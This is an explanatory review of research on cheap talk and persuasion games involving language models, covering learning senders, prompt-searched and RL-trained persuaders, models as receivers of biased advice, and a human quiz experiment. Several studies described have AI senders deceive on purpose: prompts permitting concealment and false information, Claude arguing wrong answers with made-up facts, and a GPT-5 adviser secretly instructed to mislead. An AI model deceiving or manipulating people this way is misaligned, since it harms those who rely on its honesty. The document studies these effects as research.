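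o3's failure against the program had little to do with how many facts it stated. It stated 4.0 facts per game and succeeded 65 percent of the time when it was shown the preferences, compared with 5.3 facts and 6 percent when it wasn't. The target already had five of the facts, and repeating those did no harm, so the outcome depended on which of the other four o3 mentioned. These models, all from 2025 or earlier, tend to reveal too much, but their more basic mistake is to reveal the wrong things because they speak before establishing what the listener will do with the information. Making them say less wouldn't correct that. When the steered Llama players gave vaguer clues, for example, the clues stopped helping their own side.

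## Senders that learn inside the game

A roofer could reach the equilibrium partition without calculating it, by trying different phrases on thousands of homeowners and repeating the ones that made money. Most of the model senders so far could not learn this way, because they read about their payoffs in a prompt and their earnings did not change the model. A few researchers have let senders learn from their payoffs, and the results depend heavily on whether the receiver was learning too.

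### Two learners without language

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two very simple programs play the Crawford–Sobel game. The state is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The sender picks one of six messages, which have no meaning to begin with, and the receiver picks one of 11 actions between 0 and 1. For each state, the sender keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each message earns, and for each message the receiver keeps an estimate of what each action earns. After every round, each program moves the estimate it used towards the payoff $r$ it received:

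$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much each new payoff changes an estimate. Both programs usually choose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes experiment, less often over time. They keep no record of individual rounds, so they can't build a reputation or punish a lie. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each bias, each lasting up to ten million rounds.

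With only six states, the equilibria differ from those of the continuous game. Exact truth-telling is an equilibrium up to a bias of 0.1, because claiming the next state up would push the receiver's action past the sender's ideal and leave it further away than the truth would. Applying the same reasoning to groups of states gives the most informative equilibrium at each bias.

| Bias | States that share a message | Uncertainty about the state removed |
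|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 100% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.8, 1} | 56% |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | {0, 0.2} and {0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | 36% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | {0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | 25% |
| Above 0.3 | All (babbling) | 0% |

The programs nearly always ended up at or very near an equilibrium, and they communicated less as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative. They tended to settle on the less informative of the two when the sender was almost indifferent between them.

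At smaller biases, the learners revealed less than they could have. Once the bias reached about 0.05, they had already moved to the equilibrium that becomes the best one only above 0.1, although exact truth-telling was still an equilibrium and would have given both players higher payoffs. They came closer to the best equilibrium when they experimented for longer. These learners tend to reveal too little, whereas students and prompted language models reveal too much. Condorelli and Furlan note that simple reinforcement learning fits the human data poorly.

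One variation did not end in equilibrium. When low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring every message, and the sender earned more. This cannot happen in equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore the sender. Condorelli and Furlan suspect that the receiver had several equally good actions to choose from, but they have no convincing explanation.

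### A receiver that adjusts at once

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows that an adapting receiver doesn't guarantee that the sender reaches equilibrium. Its sender learns in much the same way, while its receiver always gives the best reply to the sender's current strategy. The paper proves that if the sender's strategy settles, it settles near an equilibrium, but that it never settles near one when the bias exceeds a small threshold, which is 0.025 with the 21 states simulated. Above that threshold, the sender therefore keeps changing its messages forever.

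In the simulations, senders used one message for the highest states and kept changing the messages for the lower ones. A sender in a low state learns to use the message of the state just above, because it does better when the receiver chooses a higher action. That message then implies a lower state, so the senders who already used it switch to a higher message too. Eventually senders stop using the lowest message except in occasional experiments, and the receiver treats it as uninformative and chooses an action near the middle. Senders with middling states then learn to use this message, and the cycle continues.

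The same thing would happen if the roofer kept adding four points and the homeowner kept subtracting them. The meaning of the reports would drift, but they would stay informative because the homeowner adjusts for the additions. At biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender and receiver both earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. So a sender can keep revealing more than equilibrium allows even when it learns from its payoffs and faces a receiver it can't fool.

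The two sets of simulations differ in how long the programs experiment, as well as in the speed of the receiver. Calvano and colleagues let their sender experiment a little forever, which keeps disturbing any equilibrium it approaches, while Condorelli and Furlan's programs gradually stop experimenting. Nobody has yet varied experimentation and the receiver's speed separately. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who adjusts more slowly than the sender would get less information, because the sender would keep exaggerating to influence a receiver whose behaviour has already changed.

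### Searching for the best prompt

The senders in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* write whole letters, but the learning happens in their prompts, and the underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B, stays the same. In the game between a professor and a recruiter, a model first invents a student's background, including grades, projects and internships. The sender reads it together with a short instruction about writing style, such as a positive tone, and writes a recommendation letter. The receiver reads the letter and a style instruction of its own, then decides whether to hire. These style instructions are the players' strategies, which reduces an endless choice of letters to something a solver can search:

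1. Each player starts with one style instruction.
2. The players try every pairing of their instructions, which produces a table of average payoffs.
3. The solver computes an equilibrium of that table, usually a mix of several instructions for each player.
4. For each player, a language model proposes eight new instructions at a time, sees how they score against the other player's mix, and tries to improve on the best ten.
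5. The best new instruction joins the table, and the process repeats until neither player finds anything new.

The researchers tested the method on three persuasion games with known solutions. Two are the hiring and courtroom games, where the sender should recommend half of the weak students and present 3/7 of the innocent defendants as guilty. In the third game, police announce which miles of road they patrol. Suppose they patrol 20 miles out of 100, speeding on a mile is worth 1 to a driver, and the fine for being caught is 3. Without an announcement, the expected fine is 0.6 a mile, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police honestly announce the 20 patrolled miles, drivers slow down only there. If the police also name 40 miles they don't patrol, a third of the named miles have an officer, so the expected fine on each is exactly 1, and drivers who obey when indifferent slow down on all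 60.

The researchers measured how close the players came to equilibrium using *exploitability*, the amount a player could still gain by switching to a better strategy. It fell to about 0.1 after ten iterations in a version that sorted every message into one of two categories, such as "recommend" or "don't recommend". If that figure is in the games' own payoff units, it is not negligible, since the prosecutor's best rule earns only 0.3 more than full honesty. The measure also includes only better strategies that the search finds, so a weak search would make the players look closer to equilibrium than they are. Performance dropped slightly when the researchers removed the sorting and used the letters as written.

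The method also steers the sender towards the predicted result by penalising messages that the receiver would do better to disobey. In the hiring game, the professor's best rule is to recommend half of the weak students, and the penalty begins once the professor recommends more than half. A sender rewarded for each hire and penalised beyond that point has a reason to stop near one half even if the recruiter would believe anything. Removing the penalty changed the rate of lying considerably.

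The receiver's prompt normally includes the sender's style instructions and how often the sender uses each one. Removing this commitment had little effect, which is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the theory predicts that a sender without commitment loses all influence. The researchers suggest that a sender who plays for long enough needs a reputation anyway. A simpler explanation is that the commitment gave the receiver little information. A recruiter who knows that a professor writes in a positive tone still doesn't know what share of weak students get a positive letter.

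The prompts also encourage lying by allowing the professor to "conceal, confuse, or even provide some false information". Another model rates how well each letter hides the truth so that the professor can revise it. The results therefore show that a search over prompts can find roughly the right amount of deception when the designers suggest deceiving and penalize overdoing it, but not that a language model would find that amount without this help.

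In a five-round version where the receiver could see the history, senders were fairly honest at first, learned that lying benefited them, and then lied less once receivers started to retaliate. The researchers had no exact solution to compare this with, but the final rate of lying was fairly low.

### Training against one fixed receiver

Cheng and You changed the sender's weights instead of its prompt. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on about 2,700 examples from the debate collections they also used to test larger models. The reward was the rise in the receiver's support for the claim. They tried PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that make a model more likely to repeat responses that received a higher reward than expected. The receiver during training was always Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights stayed fixed. The table shows the average gain over three rounds on the seven-point scale and includes DeepSeek-R1,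 which had none of this training, for comparison.

| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

The gain nearly doubled against the receiver used in training, but this closed only 16 percent of the gap to DeepSeek-R1. The trained model still gained slightly less than an untrained Llama-3.1-8B sender, which gained 0.42. In a single round, the trained model's gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03, which could easily be chance.

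The largest improvement came with Mistral-7B, a receiver the sender hadn't trained against. Cheng and You reasonably conclude that the sender didn't only learn to exploit quirks of its training receiver. It may still have learned to exploit a weakness that small models share, such as deferring to anyone who sounds well informed. Even before the sender's training, Mistral-7B moved by 1.34 points on average, while a Bayesian receiver that rounds to whole numbers can't move by more than 1. A larger gain with such a receiver doesn't necessarily mean that the sender informs it better. The improvement with Qwen2.5-7B was small enough to be due to chance.

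### What a fixed receiver teaches

When the receiver is fixed, the sender faces an ordinary optimisation problem and can learn a best reply to that receiver. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating the other player as part of the environment is exact when that player is fixed but fails when both are learning. An equilibrium also requires the receiver's strategy to be a best reply to the sender's, and a fixed receiver cannot adapt its strategy to meet that condition.

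A roofer trained with a homeowner who believes every report learns to overstate the worn share by four points. If the homeowner always subtracts four points, the roofer learns to add eight. Training would produce the equilibrium partition only if the homeowner were already limited to the partition's four actions, in which case the equilibrium would come from whoever programmed the homeowner.

In persuasion the problem is worse, because the sender wants the same outcome whatever the truth is. Let $\rho(a\mid m)$ be the probability that the frozen receiver gives the score $a$ after the message $m$. For any given claim, the message that earns the highest reward is

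$$m^*\in\arg\max_m\;\sum_{a=1}^{7}\rho(a\mid m)\,a$$

The sender's reward doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. A perfectly trained sender would make the same argument whether the claim was true or false, so a calibrated receiver would ignore the argument. The sender's gain lasts in training only because the receiver never finds out how often the sender was wrong.

Letting the receiver learn removes this problem but doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, which cycle endlessly. Garrido-Merchán also cites theorems that rule out any general method of reaching equilibrium when each player adjusts without using the other's payoffs. The receiver in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* adapts, but a solver computes an equilibrium at every step, so the players don't have to find one themselves.

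The experiments also differ in what they can show about lying. Condorelli and Furlan's messages get their meaning only from how the programs use them, so they can be uninformative but not false. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* reports how often the sender misrepresented a bad state and how often it was honest about a good one. Only the first rate tests a willingness to lie, because a professor who hides a strong student's strengths gains nothing and loses a hire. When the researchers replaced the model with a version of Llama without alignment training, the sender was no longer always honest about good states. They attribute the change to the lack of alignment training, but these lapses look more like mistakes than lies because the sender had nothing to gain from them.

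Cheng and You's reward doesn't depend on whether an argument is accurate, and their main results don't measure accuracy. They observe that the trained sender includes more information and expresses more calibrated confidence. But their receiver can't look anything up, so a made-up statistic can receive as much reward as a real one. To test what the sender learned, researchers could freeze it and train the receiver on its arguments, using claims with known answers and rewarding accurate scores. If the arguments carry information, the retrained receiver should score true claims higher and false claims lower than it could without reading them. It won't become more accurate by reading them if the sender has only learned to sound convincing.

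## Models as receivers and as stand-ins for human receivers

Suppose the roofer also recommends a protective coating and earns a commission on each sale. The commission should make the homeowner trust the recommendation less, especially if the roofer cares little about customers. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models discount advice in this way.

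They took their standard of rational discounting from earlier work by the psychologist Kerem Oktar, a member of the team, and others. In that model, the adviser weighs the listener's payoff $R_L$ against the adviser's own payoff $R_S$:

$$R=\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)R_S$$

The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 for a purely selfish adviser to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The adviser is more likely to recommend the product when $R$ is larger. The listener knows this and infers the product's probable value from the recommendation.

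Say the coating is equally likely to be good or useless. Buying it is worth 1 to the homeowner if it is good and −1 if it is useless, and the roofer earns a commission $c$ on a sale. If the roofer expects the homeowner to buy whatever the roofer recommends, then

$$\Pr(\text{recommend})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4[\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)c]}}$$

The 4 is arbitrary and makes the roofer fairly consistent. Without a commission, a roofer with $\lambda=0.5$ recommends 88 percent of good coatings and 12 percent of useless ones, so a recommendation raises the homeowner's belief that the coating is good from 50 to 88 percent. With a commission of 2, the same roofer recommends nearly every good coating and 88 percent of the useless ones, so a recommendation raises that belief only to 53 percent.

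| Roofer's benevolence $\lambda$ | No commission | Commission of 1 | Commission of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 66% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% | 95% |

How much a rational listener discounts advice for a commission therefore depends on how selfish the adviser is. The larger commission lowers the homeowner's belief by 35 points when the roofer is half selfish and by less than 3 when the roofer is nearly altruistic. These responses aren't an equilibrium, because the roofer expects the homeowner to take the advice at face value, while the homeowner accounts for the roofer's incentive.

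### Vignettes and real advertisements

In the main controlled test, language models judged recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine. The recommendations came from sixteen advisers, one for each combination of four relationships, such as stranger or friend, and four levels of payment. Each language model also rated how trustworthy the advisers were and how attractive the payments were, and Wu and colleagues put those ratings into the rational model. The test therefore checks whether a language model's discounting of advice follows from its own ratings of trust and incentives.

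| Model | Correlation with the rational listener | Correlation with human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models that answer directly did best, and the reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse. DeepSeek-R1's average combines a correlation of 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself with one of −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one.

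High correlations show that a model discounts the right advisers, but they don't measure whether the discounts are large enough. If a homeowner's estimate in every cell of the commission table were half as far from 50 percent as the rational listener's, the two sets of estimates would still correlate perfectly. The design also made the relevant facts easy to notice, because each model judged all sixteen advisers in one conversation where little else changed.

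Another test compared advice with information that the adviser didn't mean to share. Two players estimated how many more blue than yellow dots a picture contained, and the second player saw either the first player's advice or, by spying, the first player's actual answer. People moved 34 percent of the way towards advice and 37 percent towards a spied answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gave advice less weight than spied answers, especially when the players were competing. When the models reasoned step by step, both advice and spied answers influenced them more, and they moved more than 60 percent of the way in three of four conditions.

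For a more natural test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the product names. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the channel's gain from the deal. Correlations with the rational listener fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in 8, but the highest correlation was 0.31.

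Wu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to distracting detail. Correlations were mostly higher for short transcripts than for long ones. However, 6 of the 24 correlations in that comparison equal zero to fourteen decimal places, which suggests that the fitted model sometimes predicted the same rating for every video.

The drop may have causes other than gullibility. The models judged each video in a separate conversation, so they couldn't compare advisers. Every channel had a sponsor, which probably left less variation in incentives for the models to respond to. The rational model also leaves out what the segment reveals about the product, which a sensible listener would use. Showing models the same segment with and without the sponsorship would test discounting more directly.

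### Following advice that the model rates as harmful

Newer models also trust advisers too readily. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on three kinds of task: finding a safe download among dangerous websites, choosing the best second-hand deal and picking the code change that fixes a security flaw. GPT-5 sent them suggestions. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

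Without advice, the models solved about 71 percent of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. If a share $p$ of advisers is malicious, the average effect of having an adviser is

$$19.9(1-p)-40.6\,p$$

This is positive only when fewer than a third of advisers are malicious. Above that share, the models would do better to ignore every suggestion. The same was true of the students in Cai and Wang's game at the largest bias. Both the models and the students trusted more than the theory predicts. But the models didn't know what the adviser wanted, so this experiment, unlike the vignettes, measures how much they trust an adviser by default.

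The models could often tell good suggestions from bad ones. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, every model's average rating was positive for helpful advice and negative for malicious advice. A program then used these ratings to estimate how useful the adviser was and decide whether to use the advice. This brought performance under malicious advice back to roughly the level without advice and kept most of the benefit of helpful advice. Asking for a rating may have made the models examine the suggestion more closely. With only 24 tasks, the differences between individual models are uncertain.

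A model told to apply Bayes' rule may still fail to allow for the sender's motives. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models to act as prosecutors in games based on transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. GPT-5-mini played the court and started with a 50 percent belief in guilt. When it was told to update as a Bayesian, the trained prosecutors raised that belief by an average of 43 to 50 percentage points, out of a possible 50. One prosecutor left the court practically certain of guilt in every case under this instruction. A rational court's average belief would have stayed at 50 percent. GPT-5-mini seems to have updated on the evidence without accounting for the prosecutor's role in selecting and presenting it.

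### One sender, three receivers

If receivers differ in how much they discount, a sender's score depends on which receiver the experimenter picked. Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1 argue for the same kinds of claims to three small models. In a single round, it moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. The table also includes the 3-billion-parameter sender they trained with reinforcement learning.

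| Sender | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained with PPO | 0.03 | 0.71 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 1.48 |

Replacing the weakest sender with DeepSeek-R1 adds between 0.10 and 0.27 points, while replacing Llama with Mistral as the receiver adds at least 1.22. The choice of receiver therefore matters several times as much as the choice of sender. An untrained 3B model appears far more persuasive when the receiver is Mistral than DeepSeek-R1 does when the receiver is Llama.

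How senders compare with each other also depends on the receiver. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly ahead of the trained small model when Llama is the receiver, but the two senders are level or nearly so with the other two receivers. The order of the receivers by how far they moved also changed with the number of rounds. Llama moved least in one round, but further than Qwen after three.

A gain such as 1.48 points therefore describes a pair of models and can't be compared with a score from an experiment that used another receiver. Subtracting a weak sender's gain with the same receiver would make scores more comparable. DeepSeek-R1's leads over the untrained model (0.24, 0.10 and 0.27 points) vary much less than its raw gains. Even a corrected score wouldn't show how much the sender would move people, unless the receiver responds to messages as people do.

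### Predicting people from simulated travellers

In *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) examined whether simulated receivers can supply the data that experimenters normally collect from people. They used a version of the hotel game in which the traveller earns a point for accepting a good hotel or refusing a poor one. The expert is a program with one of six strategies, such as always sending the best review. An earlier experiment had collected 71,579 decisions from 210 people who played this version on their phones.

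The researchers had five chat models play the traveller thousands of times. The prompts assigned personas, such as an optimist or someone who cares about location, to vary the models' behaviour. The researchers then trained a small neural network on the simulated decisions and used it to predict what 100 real people did in each round.

| Source of the training data | Simulated players | Correct predictions about people |
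|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 4,096 | 79.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,024 | 77.3% |
| Simple rule based on the review's tone | 4,096 | 76.6% |
| Chat-Bison | 4,096 | 76.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1,024 | 75.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 71.9% |

Always predicting the more common decision would be right about 58 percent of the time. Trained on 512 simulated Qwen players, the network already reached 78.2 percent accuracy and beat a network trained on 110 real people. The advantage is small, though, and depends on having many more simulated players than human ones. The simple rule guesses a review's score from its text and accepts the hotel if the guess is high enough. It ignores earlier rounds, yet it produced better training data than three of the five models.

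The best results still required human data. Shapira and colleagues took Llama-3-8B, the weakest source in the table, and trained it further on the decisions of the 110 people. Networks trained on its simulated players reached 80.1 percent accuracy. Adding the human decisions to the network's training data left accuracy unchanged but cut the *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident the network is and how often it is right, from 0.15 to 0.08. Without any human data, calibration was worse than for a network trained on people.

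An experimenter who wants to replace laboratory subjects with a model usually needs to know the compliance rate, not whether a particular traveller accepts a particular hotel. A network that mispredicts 21 percent of decisions could still get the compliance rate exactly right if its errors cancel out, or be off by 21 percentage points if they all go in the same direction.

Simulated travellers seem to be useful because they remember earlier rounds. Models that reacted to the last two rounds as people did produced better training data, while those that reacted to a review's tone more like people did tended to produce worse data. Five models are too few to establish this, but limiting Llama-3-8B's view of the history to one or two rounds also lowered accuracy. The approach also worked in GLEE's buyer–seller game, where a predictor trained on 1,024 games between models predicted human buyers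 better than one trained on 72 games with people, provided that it saw at least four earlier rounds.

### Equations in place of personas

Personas are a loose way to describe how someone changes their mind. Cheng and colleagues gave models a formula instead, one of several that psychologists and economists use to describe human errors. In the version by the economist David Grether, the receiver multiplies the odds of guilt by the strength of the evidence, as Bayes' rule requires, but distorts both:

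$$\text{new odds}=(\text{old odds})^{\alpha}\times(\text{strength of evidence})^{\beta}$$

A Bayesian has $\alpha=\beta=1$. A Bayesian judge who starts with a 30 percent probability of guilt, and hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent, ends at 63 percent. Given the same starting probability and evidence, a judge who underreacts to evidence ($\beta=0.5$) ends at 46 percent and acquits, while a judge who neglects the starting odds ($\alpha=0.5$) ends at 72 percent.

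To compare the two methods, Cheng and colleagues fitted the equation to the verdicts in 446 Old Bailey sessions, which covered 56,623 cases. They then picked ten sessions at random and had seven models predict the verdicts, using either the fitted equation or a persona that described the same tendencies in words. Five models were more accurate with the equation, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 improved most, from 71.1 to 80.2 percent. Both Llama models were slightly less accurate with it, and Llama-3.3-70B predicted 79.6 percent of verdicts correctly with the persona alone, almost equal to the best result with an equation.

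The improvement may also overstate what the method would achieve on new cases. Cheng and colleagues describe no held-out verdicts, so the fitted numbers contained information about the verdicts the models had to predict. The numbers are meant to describe a judge, but the paper's sample transcript ends with the name of the jury that tried the case, and a session could involve several juries. A fair test would fit the formula to half of a session, predict the rest, and compare the result with always answering "guilty".

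Small models follow such formulas poorly, but training helps. After reinforcement learning on a mix of formulas, three small models came 26.5 percent closer to the correct beliefs on average, even with settings outside the training range. But training on Grether's formula alone made all three worse at simulating people who cling to what they already believe. The method therefore needs the right account of how people err, and economists still disagree about that even for simple cheap talk.

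### Before and after alignment training

All these stand-ins were chat models, and chat training may make a model a worse stand-in. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then turn it into an *aligned model* by training it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models as predictors of 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. They showed each model the game so far and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible next decisions, such as "yes" and "no". In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with what people did won. They also ran the test on one-shot games and on choices between lotteries.

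| Human decisions | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Buying from a seller over 20 rounds (persuasion) | 32 | 4 |
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with two moves | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with two moves | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The persuasion game comes from GLEE and has people as the buyers. Base models predicted the buyers' choices better than aligned models did, and their lead was larger when the seller knew the product's quality. In one-shot games, aligned models predicted people's choices better. Their predictions also correlated more strongly with equilibrium, at 0.41 on average compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices in those games correlated with equilibrium at 0.62, so moving towards equilibrium improved the predictions.

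Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by what alignment training rewards. In a standard description of that training, the new probability of an answer $x$ is proportional to the old probability $\pi_0(x)$ times a factor that grows with its reward $r(x)$:

$$\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to its old behaviour. Suppose the training multiplies the odds of the approved answer by six. In a simple one-shot choice where 90 percent of people take the sensible option and the base model predicts 60 percent, the training raises the prediction to the correct 90 percent. Now suppose that 40 percent of buyers whom a seller has cheated twice would buy from that seller again, and that the base model predicts this correctly. If raters approve of buying again, the same training raises the prediction to 80 percent, twice the true rate.

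The example leaves out that the shift must vary with the history to lower the correlation as much as the table shows. It could, for instance, be largest where real buyers retaliate. If training shifted every prediction in the same direction by the same factor, the predictions would keep their order and the correlation would barely fall. The researchers didn't measure rewards for these decisions, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

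"Normative" can also mean either what raters approve of or what game theory prescribes. Raters may approve of cooperation and fairness, while equilibrium in a Prisoner's Dilemma requires defection. So a preference for approved behaviour can't by itself explain why aligned models moved closer to equilibrium in one-shot games. Shapira and colleagues point out that such games are common in textbooks, and training may have reinforced the textbook answers.

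Alternatively, base models may just be good at continuing a pattern. Someone who has bought in eight rounds out of ten will probably buy again, and a model can predict this without understanding trust or retaliation. This would also explain why the base models' advantage appeared only from the second round. In the first round of the persuasion game, aligned models won 30 comparisons to 23, a difference that could be chance. Comparing the base models with a rule that repeats the person's last decision would show how much of their success comes from copying.

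The persuasion result has narrower support than the overall count suggests. Only 36 of the 120 pairs passed the filters for that game, which removed models that gave too little probability to the possible decisions and pairs in which neither model predicted people well. The checks with other prompt wordings covered only bargaining and negotiation. All the models had open weights, and the people had played against language models, though in the persuasion game they didn't know it. The experiment measured the models' predictions of people's decisions, so it doesn't show that aligned models play closer to equilibrium as buyers.

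Using base models as simulated receivers wouldn't be straightforward either. They assigned about 90 percent probability to valid decisions when the prompt ended in a half-finished line of structured text for them to complete, but less than 10 percent when it didn't. A model that depends this heavily on the prompt's format to give a valid answer would probably struggle to follow a persona or one of Cheng and colleagues' equations.

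## People as receivers in paid experiments

Simulated receivers are useful only if they respond as people do. Several experiments have put people in the receiver's role, with money at stake. In two of them, the adviser knew or had evidence about which of two options was right, and a random draw decided which option it had to promote.

A draw of this kind gives a simple theoretical benchmark. Suppose a roof needs either slate or tile, the roofer knows which, and a coin toss decides which material earns the roofer a commission. A roofer who cares only about the commission recommends slate half the time, whatever the roof needs. If the homeowner knows about the toss and thinks slate is right with probability $p$, then after hearing "slate" the homeowner should still think it is right with probability $p$.

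$$\Pr(\text{slate is right}\mid\text{"slate"})=\frac{\tfrac12\,p}{\tfrac12\,p+\tfrac12(1-p)}=p$$

The recommendation alone is therefore babbling. The roofer's reasons may still be informative if good reasons are easier to find for the right material. If the roofer can give a convincing argument for the right material 80 percent of the time and for the wrong one 60 percent of the time, a convincing argument multiplies the odds that the recommended material is right by 80/60. A homeowner with no opinion goes from 50 to 57 percent confidence in the recommended material, but one who is 70 percent sure of the other material goes only from 30 to 36 percent and shouldn't switch.

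Advice can't make such a homeowner choose worse on average across both results of the toss, because the homeowner can always ignore it. A homeowner who ignores it still ends up with the promoted material half the time, so a compliance rate of 50 percent, rather than zero, indicates that the adviser hasn't influenced the receiver.

### A quiz with persuaders on both sides

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people in the United States, 354 as persuaders and 888 as quiz takers. Each quiz had ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some were trivia, some offered an invented wrong answer (is New Zealand or "New Tasmania" southeast of Australia?), and some were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted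 with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For each question, a random draw assigned the persuader the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans won bonuses of £10, twice the basic fee. Claude's prompt allowed it to lie, and the rules barred participants from searching the web, so most claims were cheap talk, except those a quiz taker could check from memory. One quiz taker, who had placed New Zealand to the northeast, accepted Claude's point that New Tasmania isn't a real place. Another read the false claims that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour* and that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship, which are hard to refute without looking them up.

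| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, both directions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| Compliance when arguing for the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Compliance when arguing for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 percent right. If quiz takers ignored a persuader, they would choose the answer it argued for 50 percent of the time. Claude raised that rate by 17.5 points and human persuaders raised it by 9.9. Claude's lead was larger when it argued for the wrong answer. Its small lead when arguing for the right answer was no longer statistically significant once Liu and colleagues excluded the twelve questions that more than 90 percent of solo quiz takers answered correctly.

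When Claude argued for the right answer, people complied 88.6 percent of the time but were right only 82.4 percent of the time. These two figures in the table should match, but they differ because of the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody knew on the day of the quiz. The persuaders saw the trend of the previous two weeks, and Liu and colleagues scored compliance as if that trend would continue. They scored accuracy two weeks later against what had happened. On four of the 18 forecasting questions, the outcome went against the trend, so anyone who followed a "truthful" persuader on those four was scored as compliant but wrong.

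Without the forecasts, people complied with Claude 94.0 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 40.0 percent of the time when it argued for a wrong one. Their accuracy was therefore 94.0 and 60.0 percent, which Liu and colleagues put at about 14 points above and 19 points below that of solo quiz takers. The solo quiz takers had no persuader to comply with, so accuracy is the measure to use when comparing the groups.

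### Why Claude persuaded more, and why it wore off

Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than compliance with human persuaders, but it fell by about one point per question while compliance with humans stayed flat. By the tenth question, Claude's lead was roughly 4 points. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, on which compliance fell by 1.6 points per question. When Claude argued for the right answer, compliance fell by 0.5 points per question, which could be due to chance.

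The quiz takers learned the correct answers only at the end, so they could catch Claude misleading them only when they already knew the answer. Liu and colleagues identified such moments as those when a quiz taker stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. These quiz takers' compliance fell from 72.6 percent before the first such moment to 60.5 percent after it. The comparison itself may produce part of this drop, because the questions before someone first resists can't include any resistance. But the same would apply to human persuaders, and compliance with them barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 percent. Quiz takers seem to have become more like a calibrated receiver, though one who had fully learned that Claude argued for the wrong answer half the time would have complied 50 percent of the time.

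Claude also wrote more than the humans, about 70 words per question compared with 14, and the humans hedged roughly 40 percent more often than the models did. In a joint analysis of the writing features, only the use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" still helped explain Claude's lead, statistically accounting for about 1.4 of the nearly 8 points. The wording was not randomized, so the persuasive effect may come from something else that accompanies these words.

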